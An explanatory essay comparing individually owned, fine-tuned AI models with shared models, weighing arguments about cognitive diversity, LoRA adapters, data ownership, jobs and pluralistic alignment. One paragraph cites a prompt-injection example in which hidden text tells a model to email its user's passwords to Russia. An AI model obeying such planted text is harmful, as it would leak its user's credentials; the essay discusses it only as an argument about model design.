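# Individually owned AI models versus shared AI models: which better preserves differences in how people think

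## What a personal model is and how it differs from a shared one

A shared model is a language model that a company trains once and offers in the same form to all its customers. Most people who use AI to write, plan or program use one of a few shared models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training is expensive, but the company spreads the expense over all its customers. It can also reduce the cost of each answer by batching, which means answering many customers in one pass through the model. A personal model is one that somebody has trained further on a single person's data and that this person controls.

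The choice between a personal and a shared model affects price, capability, privacy and safety. But some engineers and companies argue for personal models mainly to preserve cognitive diversity, meaning the differences in people's views, knowledge, skills and ways of approaching a problem. They fear that people who take their questions to the same few models will come to think alike. George Hotz, whose company tiny corp sells computers for running AI, complained in *tiny corp's product* (geohot, 2026) that everyone now has the same assistant, "with the same weights, the same desires, and the same biases". Thinking Machines, the AI company that Mira Murati founded, similarly complained in its 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* that a handful of places train most of the AI in use and then freeze it. Both companies sell tools for personal models.

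### Weights, prompts and adapters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, arranged in grids called matrices. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another, and arrives at a likely next token (a word or piece of a word). It then repeats this for each following token. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves.

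Training has two main stages. In the first, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In the second stage, called post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. This shapes the model's tone and teaches it how to help and when to refuse. Any further training on a smaller, chosen set of data is called fine-tuning.

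Outsiders can fine-tune a model on their own machines only if they have its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and train further. *Inkling* (Willison, 2026) describes a recent open-weight model of that name from Thinking Machines. It has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Nobody proposes to train a personal model from scratch, because one person produces far too little data. Someone who wrote a thousand words every day for fifty years would leave about 18 million words, less than a millionth of Inkling's training set. In practice, a personal model is a shared base model with a comparatively tiny amount of further training on one person's data.

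The cheapest way to adapt a model to its user is prompt personalisation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds text about the user to the prompt. Users can write this text themselves, or software can compile it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now compiles it through a background process that reviews past chats, records what may be useful, and updates the record over time, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. The effect on an answer can be large. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it recommends a particular flash trigger that fits the user's camera and housing.

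Geohot calls this "costuming", and it is an open question whether everything unique about a person fits into a ten-kilobyte text file. Thinking Machines also holds that a prompt changes a model's superficial behavior but not its deeper habits. The underwater example doesn't refute them, because it concerns facts about a camera and their claim is about judgement and values. But neither supports the claim with an experiment.

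Changing the weights themselves used to mean storing a complete new copy of the model for each version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this that is now the usual one. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix W and adds a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can be added to W, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W does. Their shared inner dimension is called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of numbers in B and A as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. For example, if W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the correction has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of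 the original. Together, all such corrections to a model's matrices form an adapter.

The adapter's small size limits what it can express. Matrix A reduces 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so anything the new training adds at that point in the model has to pass through those 16 numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base and moves away from it only as far as training on the new data pushes it.

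When many people each have a personal model, the most important saving is in storage. Hu and colleagues calculated this saving for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020. A full copy took up 350 gigabytes and an adapter about 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions sharing one full copy therefore needed about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

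It is less settled how much quality an adapter loses compared with full fine-tuning. In tests by Hu and colleagues, adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the method often gives worse output, but that Thinking Machines has since described a version of similar quality to full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tested tasks such as classifying sentences, summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. Good results on those tasks are weak evidence that an adapter can capture how a particular person weighs a decision.

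### Degrees of ownership

A model may be trained on one person's data, controlled by that person, or both. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it unmodified on a laptop can keep their data private and use the model indefinitely, but its weights are the same as in every other copy. A company can tune a model closely to one customer and keep it on the company's own servers. Available arrangements differ in who can read the data, who can change the model and who can take it away.

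A hosted chatbot with memory gives the user the least control. The company holds both the chats and whatever its software has recorded from them. OpenAI says authorised staff may open consumers' chats for reasons that include support, legal matters and improving its models. It also trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Users can correct or delete what the system has remembered, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory made from it. Users cannot change the model's weights, and the company can change or retire the model for everybody at once.

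With a hosted adapter, the customer supplies training data, and the company trains the adapter and keeps it. The weights differ from customer to customer, but the company still receives the data and the conversations, and it decides how long the tuned model stays available. OpenAI, for example, retires fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models, so those built on its GPT-4o models are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. Eight days earlier, even existing customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs through the self-serve platform.

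A customer who can download the adapter, by contrast, can keep it after leaving the service. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Tinker, one such service, lets developers fine-tune open-weight models with a few lines of code while Thinking Machines manages the hardware. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export the result, either as a small adapter or merged with its base into one standalone model. The adapter is useless without its base model, because BA is a correction to that model's particular weights, W. Downloading it therefore amounts to ownership only if the base weights are open too.

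While a customer's work is on Tinker, Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to review the content, by machine or by hand, though the company undertakes not to train its own models on it. The company may also drop any base model from the service, and it may end the contract at any time on written notice. Customers who have not broken the terms then normally get thirty days to export their work. Once the files are on the customer's own machine, the company can no longer see what the customer does with them or switch them off. Legal conditions can still apply, because Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights that the company releases and any modified version of them. The service terms also limit use to a customer's "internal business purposes". Tinker is for developers and firms, so a private person who wants their own model has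 to use it as a developer or firm would.

Owners whose computers are too small for the model can rent a bigger one, but its operator may then be able to read their data. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) points out that messages to cloud models are ordinarily held there as plain text. A trusted execution environment decrypts them only inside a sealed part of the processor, which the machine's operator cannot read. The operator can still turn the machine off, but an owner who has kept a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere. Sealed hardware does not by itself make a model personal. Anthropic notes, in a paper on running models this way, that the weights usually belong to the organisation that trained them. In that case only that organisation can change or withdraw the model, so its users would gain privacy but no variety.

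If a model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else can read the data without breaking into the machine or seizing it, nobody else can alter the weights, and no company can retire the model. geohot wants to go further and have a computer at home that keeps updating the model's weights from its owner's conversations, though he says this is "many years away". Gwern's *Guardian Angels* is more ambitious about what a model is trained on than about where it runs. It proposes models that emulate their user's values and preferences, to amplify the user rather than replace them. A model tuned to write emails in its owner's style would also meet the definition of a personal model, but it would do much less to preserve differences in how people think.

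### Differences between people, and how studies measure them

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) divides cognitive diversity into variety of language, perspective and reasoning. Homogenisation is a fall in any of these across a population. Variety across a population differs from the range of ideas one person meets, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a hundred people each have a different idea for a school fundraiser. If they instead take their ideas from the same chatbot, and it offers everyone the same ten, each person has ten times as many ideas but the group's total falls from a hundred to ten. Consistent with this, the paper cites findings that a language model can simulate a wider range of perspectives than any one person has, but may still be less varied overall than a real group. The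 reverse could happen if personal models kept their owners different from one another but showed them nothing unfamiliar.

Differences in views and differences in skill also need to be considered separately. Two doctors may disagree about when to stop treating a dying patient, or one may read X-rays better than the other. Few people would call it a loss if a shared model brought the weaker reader up to the level of the stronger. More people would object if it brought both doctors to the same view about dying patients. Some know-how falls between the two. Thinking Machines gives the example of chefs and shopkeepers, who each learn from their own customers things that they could not easily write down. If everyone relies on the same advice and stops acquiring such knowledge, a skill disappears, and the loss may not show up in average competence.

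Most of this is hard to observe, so researchers often measure texts instead. In a typical design, one group writes with AI help and another without, on the same task. A program called an embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive vectors pointing in similar directions. For two texts with vectors u and v, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

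similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The researchers compute this value for every pair of texts in a group (4,950 pairs for a hundred essays) and average the results. If the average is higher for the group that had AI help, that group's texts have become more alike.

The method is easy to run and repeat, but it can miss the differences that matter most here. Vectors strongly reflect subject matter, so essays for and against banning cars from a city centre may have similar vectors. Averaging also hides how the essays are grouped. Suppose five people write identical essays for the ban and five write identical essays against it, with a similarity of 0.5 between the two essays. The average over all 45 pairs is 0.72. Ten people who wrote ten different essays, each with a similarity of 0.72 to every other, would get the same score, although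 the first group produced only two distinct essays. The method also measures what people submit rather than what they believe, and it barely captures their skills. A writer may let a chatbot polish an essay without changing their mind, or may adopt its opinion and express it in their own words.

Other measures fill some of the gaps. Sourati and colleagues list counts of distinct words, comparisons of sentence structure, human judgements of variety, and tests of whether texts contradict one another. The contradiction tests would separate the two camps on the car ban. They also describe research on whether a text still reveals its author's age, personality or background. This comes closer to measuring cognitive diversity than similarity scores do, because a chatbot that varies its wording at random can produce a hundred dissimilar essays that reveal nothing about the people who asked for them.

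## The case for many individually owned models

Some advocates of personal models want to keep people different from one another. Others care more about putting scattered knowledge to use, stopping any small group from setting the values of every model, protecting people's jobs, or giving each person room to develop. A personal model could serve one of these aims but not another.

### One model for everybody

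Geohot complains that shared models seem more human every month but never learn. He predicts a "staggering" collapse in diversity if this continues. He reworks an old remark that the world might need five computers, usually attributed to the head of IBM, to say that there is a world market for "maybe five people".

On this reading, the five people in the joke are AI models. If AI comes to do most of the world's thinking, and five models do all of AI's share, then most thinking will be done by only five thinkers, however much the people using them still differ. The argument assumes that AI will take over most thinking and that geohot is right that prompts are too weak to make one model think in many different ways. It doesn't require evidence that chatbots make their users alike.

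Thinking Machines adds that the sameness may persist from one generation of models to the next. Each lab now uses its previous flagship model to write training data for the next one and to score the new model's answers. The new model tends to inherit the old one's character, and all its users get it.

Gwern blames post-training, in which developers pool the ratings of many people and train the model towards answers that suit the average rater. He cites a well-known paper on one such method, which found that people disagreed about simple summaries as much as 35% of the time and concluded that a language model could stand in for the human judges. Gwern thinks the disagreement should have raised the question of whether a single human preference exists at all. He also finds that GPT-3, from 2020, had a better grasp of his writing than GPT-5.5 Pro has in 2026, although the newer model is about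 a hundred times larger and can draw on far more of his work.

That is one writer's impression, though he is well placed to judge. If he is right, much of the sameness comes from how companies train their models, and giving each user a copy would not by itself remove it. A company could post-train a shared model to imitate many different people. Gwern says that any base model can emulate anyone, and he would build personal models on a base trained for maximum diversity.

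In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* (2026), the public policy scholar Michael Ahn expects AI models to become more varied even if nobody sets out to make them so. He compares today's AI to mainframes, the large central computers that people used through terminals before personal computers moved the work to their desks. Ahn thinks something similar will happen as small models improve and phones and laptops gain chips for running AI. Companies would still train the core models, but devices would customize them using adapters, fine-tuning and the owner's files. He sees a benefit in investment, for example, where one blind spot could move the whole market if every firm relied on the same model, whereas firms with differently trained models would make different mistakes.

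The history of the personal computer also supports a less hopeful prediction. Owning their machines allowed millions of people to run unusual software, but most didn't, and most of those machines ran the same operating system from Microsoft.

Geohot is less confident than Ahn that the work will move to people's homes. If one frozen model with a prompt is good enough, he expects the cloud to win because batching makes it cheaper. The only exceptions would be uses such as fighting robots and self-driving cars, which cannot wait for a distant server or depend on a connection. He also doesn't expect bad treatment by cloud companies to drive users away. People will put up with it if open models are poor, and if those models are good, competition between the companies running them will keep the companies in check. He thinks home computers will win only if people get real value from a model that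 keeps updating its weights as it learns from one user or organisation, since that removes the advantage of batching.

He also predicts that 90% of people will choose the cloud. If he is right, personal models would preserve the differences of a minority, and shared models would still serve almost everyone else.

### Knowledge that stays where people use it

Thinking Machines bases its main argument on the unwritten know-how of people such as chefs and shopkeepers, which changes with each day's results. The company argues that central planning failed because planners could not gather this knowledge, however intelligent they were, and that a centralised AI faces the same obstacle. It makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where people can state the goal exactly and nothing relevant is hidden. In other fields, it concludes, an AI "must itself be distributed" to benefit from distributed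 knowledge.

The point about planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), he separated scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might hold best, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows of a short-lived opportunity. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planning office because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

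He added that this solves only part of the problem. The man on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and he learns this from prices. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin is lost, the price rises. People all over the world then use less tin, and hardly any of them need to know why.

Only some of this applies to model weights. Hayek was arguing about who should make decisions, and a shipper could make his own using a shared model, just as he can using the same telephone as everyone else. He could tell the model that a ship is leaving half-empty tonight. Putting that fact into the weights would be pointless, since it would be out of date before the next round of training. Hayek's objection to statistics is also weaker against AI than against a planning office, because a language model can take in letters, photographs and sales records without anyone first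 reducing them to totals.

The argument would be stronger if AI made decisions for people instead of advising them. A company that ran ten thousand shops through one model, with no shopkeepers to notice what the model missed, would be much like Hayek's central planner. But keeping shopkeepers in charge would deal with that problem even if they all consulted the same model.

Personal models would also need a way to spread knowledge, as markets do through prices. Businesses with different models would still trade with one another, so prices would pass on some of what each had learned. But prices do little to spread a doctor's unusual theory about a disease or a teacher's way of explaining fractions. Thinking Machines hopes for many AIs that disagree, compete and learn from each other, but it does not explain how they would learn from each other if each model's knowledge were stored in weights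 that only its owner could use.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, provides better support for changing the weights. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) sets out the idea that people know things they cannot put into words, four years before *The Tacit Dimension*, the book Thinking Machines cites. For example, people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and medical students cannot diagnose a disease from a textbook's list of symptoms until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi also describes how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. People cannot type this kind of knowledge into a prompt, but training a model on many examples of what they do might capture some of it, much as a student learns from cases.

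But a shared model could learn from examples too. Traverse's *Data Research for the Non-Verifiable* describes a start-up that records people at work under controlled conditions and turns their judgement and taste into training material for AI labs. The start-up's existence weakens the claim that nobody can collect tacit knowledge centrally, though it doesn't prove that the method works. Some tacit knowledge is also shared. Most people can ride a bicycle, and all the doctors on a ward may recognise the same rash. Only tacit knowledge that others lack would make one person's model different from another's.

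Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, two critics of centralised AI, concede part of this in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025), where they accept that AI will make central planning easier and more effective. But they argue that a planner who wanted everything people know would need a camera on every corner and a microphone on every person, and that people would resist. Traverse's method is less intrusive, since a lab can pay people for what they know.

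Drago and Laine also explain why dispersed knowledge depends on cognitive diversity. People with different goals make different friends and follow different paths, so they come across different facts. For example, one person hears neighbours wishing for a coffee shop, while a large corporation misses the demand. If everyone had the same goals, any kind of AI would have less local knowledge to use.

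### Who sets a model's values

A company that trains a shared model also decides how the model should behave when people disagree about values. Thinking Machines warns that any single place where such decisions are made, "however well run", becomes a target for people who want power. A government or new owner that took over the company could change how the assistant behaves for every user at once.

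The danger would be greater if AI did most valuable work by itself, because governments would depend less on taxpayers and companies less on workers, so both would have less reason to look after people. Thinking Machines takes this point from *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Drago and Laine. The title alludes to the "resource curse" of states that live off oil and neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine argue that personal computers turned computing from a tool of large bureaucracies into one ordinary people could use, and that AI needs a similar change.

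A company could instead let each user set a shared model's values through the prompt. Thinking Machines objects that a model whose core behaviour changed easily with a prompt would be open to repeated attacks. The operator therefore has to keep that behaviour much the same for everyone. Gwern, whom Thinking Machines cites, gives the example of hidden text telling a model to email its user's passwords to Russia. A general assistant serves anyone for any purpose, so it may treat this as another legitimate request. Gwern speculates that a model trained to be one particular person would treat the text as that person treats a phishing email.

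Owning an adapter spreads power less widely than the argument implies. The base developer's values remain in the model until the owner's data alter them, so if a million owners build on the same base, its developer still has considerable influence over all of them. But owners would be protected if someone took over the developer next year, because models downloaded this year would keep their old values. That protection would weaken as the models aged and their owners wanted a newer base.

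Drago and Laine also oppose safety proposals that would put one authority in charge of AI. They cite the campaign group PauseAI's proposal for a global body with power over which models anyone may train. PauseAI concedes that centralisation could create a single point of failure. But Drago and Laine accept that spreading powerful AI would also put it in dangerous hands. They therefore want better defences against threats such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks, so that governments have less reason to tightly restrict the technology.

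### Keeping people worth employing

Geohot says people dream of an AI that does their job while they keep collecting the salary. He thinks this cannot last, because the employer could rent the model directly instead of overpaying the worker as a middleman. Only people with something "uniquely valuable" about them would have anything left to sell.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose making fine-tuning easy enough for people and small businesses to put their own knowledge and taste into a model. Later, they imagine an economy of AI agents, each tied to one person who receives the agent's earnings and pays tax on them. They founded Workshop Labs to train "billions of models, one for each person", and to keep each model private even from the company. Thinking Machines has since acquired the company.

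Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, describes in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025) how an individually owned model might protect its owner's job. He doubts that running an ordinary open-weight model at home would save anyone's job, since the employer could still hand the work to a cheap AI. He would prefer a "Colin model" that captured his voice, tastes and writing quirks, because an employer who wanted that model would have to work with him. He adds that owners would need a way to stop people stealing their models. The essay is dated June 2025, but he most likely wrote it in June 2026, since it links to a page from April 2026 and mentions the sale of Workshop Labs.

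An employer could also get round Colin without stealing his model. Employers usually hold, and often own, the emails, documents and code that their staff produce at work, so a company could train its own model of Colin. It could also offer to buy his. A worker who fears dismissal would find it hard to refuse, and after the sale he would be competing with copies of his model that can run all night. Or the company could save all of his model's output and use it to train a cheaper imitation.

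Drago and Laine suggest banning AI systems from owning assets, but this would not stop a company from owning the copy. They also want people to control their own data and keep it away from centralised AI. That might work for freelancers, who can decide what to hand over, but most employees would first need different contracts or a change in the law.

The employer may also decide it doesn't need a Colin model. Raffel himself suspects that many companies would replace a worker with a less accurate AI if it were faster and cheaper. In that case, a personal model would protect only people whose differences customers notice and will pay for. A popular novelist might be safe, but a clerk who processes invoices probably wouldn't be.

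The best answer to copying is that know-how goes out of date. Thinking Machines notes that in 2014 Toyota, long a master of automation, brought expert craftsmen back onto its production line to keep developing their skills. The man in charge explained that people need their own knowledge and skill "to teach the machine". A copy of someone's model would lack whatever that person learned after the copy was made. This would protect a fashion buyer better than a translator whose style hardly changes. It also gives a company reason to keep some of its experts, though perhaps only a few.

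Gwern is more pessimistic about people who supervise AI for a living. He appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the step that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole process. A programmer who must review the work of ten AI agents will never be worth as much as ten thousand agents that need no review, so modest help won't be enough. Gwern wants a model that makes its owner a hundred times more productive. He finishes less than one good piece of writing a month, so for him this would mean up to three a day.

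Drago and Laine offer personal models as a temporary measure. In 2025 they expected people to remain useful alongside AI for at least a few years, and they wanted to lengthen that period to give more people time to gain a stake in the new economy. They also accept that such tools may widen inequality, because the most talented people might gain the most from them.

### Choosing for oneself

Gwern also has aims beyond protecting people's jobs. He sets three principles for his "guardian angels", models that would emulate their owners. The first, enhancement, requires the model to amplify its owner and never prepare the way for someone else to replace them. The second, mental sovereignty, means that only what comes from the owner should steer the owner, which rules out a company's terms of service or its written principles for AI. The third, self-actualisation, requires the model to help its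 owner develop their ideals, morals and personality rather than settle for an average set of preferences.

These principles would produce an odd commercial product. A guardian angel would have to be rude or heretical if its owner was. No public benchmark could measure its quality, because only the owner can tell whether an answer matches or improves on what they would have said.

Gwern's concern for individuality has a precedent in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill called for different "experiments of living", arguing that people are fallible and can learn the worth of a way of life only by trying it. He regarded custom as useful evidence of what other people had learned, but gave three reasons against simply following it. First, their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, a custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person. Third,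 people develop judgement only by making choices, so they do not develop it by following even a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom.

Advice from a shared model resembles custom because it draws on what many people have written and gives similar guidance to everyone who asks. Mill would not have told people to ignore it, since he thought it absurd to live as though nobody had learned anything before. But his point about suitability favours a model that knows its owner well.

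Mill's point about choice also counts against personal models. Even if a guardian angel always chose what its owner would have chosen, it would be choosing in the owner's place. Gwern hopes that it would eventually need to ask its owner only "a few hard, informative questions per day", and he thinks these would be the decisions that deserve a person's attention. But Mill wrote that people exercise their faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. He counted the groundwork for a choice, such as observing and gathering materials, as part of that exercise, and a guardian angel would take over this groundwork.

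In 2026, Gwern set out to train a prototype model on about a gigabyte of his own writing, including more than a million chat messages. He would consider it promising if he could type one sentence describing an essay and get back a text he could publish unchanged. Such a model would make him far more productive, but he would do very little of the thinking in that essay.

Mill also denied that people matter only for what they produce. He imagined automatons that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought the world would lose a great deal by exchanging people for them. So his case for individuality doesn't depend on Raffel's hope that a distinctive person will stay employable. Mill also expected distinctive people to benefit others, who could copy the few experiments that turned out well. A private model would help others in this way only if they could see its owner's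 work or way of life.

### Where the advocates disagree

The advocates also differ over who should own a model, where it should run and why variety matters.

| Advocate | Owner | Where the model runs | Role of variety | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| geohot | A person or an organisation | A computer at home | The main aim | Sells the computers |
| Thinking Machines | Mainly organisations | Its own service, with weights that customers can download | A source of knowledge and new ideas | Sells fine-tuning |
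| Gwern | One person | Sealed hardware in the cloud | A result of amplifying each person | Proposes a start-up |
| Drago and Laine | People and small businesses | At home or in a private cloud | A way to keep people economically useful | Founded Workshop Labs |
| Raffel | One person | The owner's computer | A way to make each worker harder to replace | Academic researcher |
| Ahn | People and organisations | The owner's devices | A by-product that makes the whole system sturdier | Academic researcher |

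Geohot and Thinking Machines both insist that a prompt cannot make a model one's own. They have a particular commercial interest in this premise, since both would lose much of their market if it were false, but that does not make their arguments wrong. Raffel and Ahn, who have no such product to sell, also prefer fine-tuning but put less emphasis on its superiority.

Gwern agrees with geohot that the weights need to be trained, but they disagree about running the models on home computers. Gwern thinks most people don't want to run servers, and he calls local models a dangerous temptation. He also complains that Thinking Machines and Workshop Labs seem to have settled for simple business uses, such as training a model on a company's internal data to save computing costs. Raffel worries that the rich companies behind the best open-weight models, which are disproportionately Chinese, may stop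 giving them away as costs rise, so he wants governments to pay for some.

The most important disagreement for cognitive diversity is over who owns the model. Thinking Machines says that customers get the most from their advantages when organisations own their AI and tailor it to their goals. Suppose a law firm trains one model on the work of its five hundred lawyers. The firm may grow more distinct from its rivals, but its lawyers may grow more alike because they all share one model. When a lawyer leaves, the firm keeps the model and whatever it has learned from that lawyer's work, which is the outcome Raffel hoped a personal model would prevent.

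## The case for a few shared models

Defenders of shared models can also want people to think differently from one another. A public library offers the same books to everyone, but its readers still form different ideas because they have different questions and borrow different books.

People who favor shared models can defend a few competing ones rather than a single model for the whole world. In *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly observes that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok give largely the same facts but have distinct personalities. He considers the freedom to switch to a rival the simplest and most powerful check on the companies behind them.

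### Equal access

Once a company has trained a strong model, it can serve one more person at little extra cost, partly because it can process many users' requests together. A student can therefore consult the same model as a chief executive, even though the student could never afford the executive's lawyer. OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" first among the five principles that it says guide its models and policy work.

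Equal access to a capable model can also add to cognitive diversity. A student with an odd theory about bird migration may know nobody who could find the flaw in it or suggest a way to test it. An assistant that can help with both gives the theory a better chance of reaching other people in a form they will take seriously. Personal training most helps people who have already written down a lot of their thinking. Gwern has a gigabyte of text to train a model on, while a bus driver with equally unusual opinions may have only a few years of text messages.

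Someone who builds a personal model on open weights also starts with a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that Thinking Machines admits Inkling is not the best model available. Raffel cites evidence that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by around six months. That gap would matter most to people facing an opponent, such as a tenant fighting an eviction with a personal model while the landlord's lawyers use the strongest shared one.

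Raffel replies that models will soon be good enough to help with most kinds of work, whatever happens to the gap. He cites a benchmark index, which he calls imperfect, that places the open-weight model Qwen3.6 35B-A3B at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a good answer for someone who wants help with letters and spreadsheets, but less so for the tenant, who needs to match the other side.

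Owners also can't count on the best models becoming small enough to run at home. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes the same comparison with mainframes as Ahn and shares the hope of the hobbyists whose movement led to the Apple II. But he notes that AI is moving in the opposite direction, toward bigger models and bigger data centres, because more computing produces more intelligence. Barak and Raffel could both be right. A given level of ability may fit on smaller and smaller machines while the best models keep growing. In that case, people would always have a useful model at home, but the best models would be too big to run there.

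However, access to shared models is less equal than the argument suggests. O'Reilly used up his subscription's allowance of Anthropic's Fable model midway through a project and had to finish it with a model from OpenAI, whereas a chief executive can buy more usage. Fable also became unavailable to its users for a time, which cannot happen to a model on someone's own computer.

### One model, many outlooks

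A shared model would threaten diversity less if it could represent people who disagree. Researchers call this aim pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three forms of it. Suppose 55% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, 35% oppose the ban and 10% are undecided.

A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, and M(x) is what the model produces, the requirement is

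M(x) = W(x)

Asked about the ban, the model would explain the case for it, the case against it and the reasons for waiting.

A model with steerable pluralism faithfully adopts a particular outlook when asked. For example, it could argue as a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries, then as a parent whose child has asthma. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, counts personalisation as steerable pluralism because it steers the model towards one user's values.

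Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as the population does. In a thousand separate conversations about the ban, the model would support it about 550 times, oppose it 350 times and remain undecided 100 times. A model that always gave the most popular answer would support the ban every time and never express the views of the other 45% of residents.

Steerable pluralism does most to keep users different from one another. An Overton answer shows each person a wider range of views, but if everybody reads the same balanced list, the group may gain no diversity. Distributional pluralism varies the answers but assigns them at random, so an opponent of the ban may well receive an argument for it.

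Current models fall short on all three. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked more than 1,200 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their views (*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, 2025). On average, the models covered well under half of the distinct viewpoints. Training can probably raise that figure. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach even a single small model to give a range of perspectives.

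Steering is harder to test, because a model can make the same decisions as a person for reasons that person would reject. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed different organisations' values when making decisions for them. In one field, models whose final decisions were similarly accurate differed widely in how well their reasoning matched the organisation's. Suppose two models turn down the same loan applications, one because of the applicants' debts, as the bank intends, and the other because of their postcodes. Nobody would notice the difference until a solvent applicant from a poor district applied.

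A model's defaults can also override an instruction. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, write love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When Rios-Sialer made the story begin with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman. He argues that post-training reduces a model's diversity and that changing the model's settings during use cannot restore the lost diversity.

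A company could still fix how it trains a shared model. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary post-training made three model families worse at adapting to new examples in the prompt and at matching the spread of answers people give. They then post-trained models on more than ninety tasks with many valid answers, which often made them better at both than the base models. If the method works at the scale of a commercial assistant, a developer could apply it once and every user would benefit. The result supports Thinking Machines' complaint that today's assistants are hard to steer, but weakens the company's claim that each customer needs separate weights.

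A more lasting difficulty is that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. In Mill's day, most people would not have accepted votes for women as a reasonable position, so a model trained to cover the positions they did accept would have left it out. Thinking Machines argues that free speech and free markets let new ideas emerge and compete instead of averaging people's preferences at one time. A steerable model could help someone develop an idea that nearly everyone thinks absurd, but only if the company allowed it, whereas an owner who controlled the weights would not need permission.

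### Personalising without new weights

OpenAI argues for giving everyone the same weights and letting users adapt them. *The power of personalized AI* (2025) describes settings where users can specify the traits they want ChatGPT to have, how it should talk to them and the rules it should follow. A scientist might want it to behave like a lab assistant, and someone caring for an elderly relative might prefer a supportive tone. OpenAI says that two people's customised versions may, by design, respond very differently.

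Users need no training data, computer or technical skill for this, and they can change their minds in a minute. They also get each new model as soon as the company releases it, whereas the owner of an adapter has to retrain the adapter for each new base model.

O'Reilly's experience suggests that this kind of personalisation can go beyond tone. He packaged some of his work with Claude into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, for colleagues to use. To his surprise, the skill worked better with his own accumulated context than with somebody else's. He and his colleagues were using the same weights, so the difference came from the text surrounding the task. This is one person's report, but it counts against geohot's dismissal of such text as a costume.

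However, both of OpenAI's examples concern the role the model plays, and neither shows a user changing how the model weighs a hard decision. That fits Thinking Machines' view of prompts. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, also gives users a limited role. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

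Stored memories can also make it harder to switch models. O'Reilly moved one well-documented project from Fable to OpenAI's model by giving the new model a zip file with a description of the project's current state and the training data. The new model continued where the old one had stopped. He could not move his whole working relationship with Claude so easily, because much of it consisted of accumulated context and habits that he did not know how to export. He wants a standard format for memories that any model could read.

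Such a standard would make personalised shared models attractive because text, unlike an adapter, can in principle move from one model to another. A person could own a portable file of their memories and rent whichever model was best that year.

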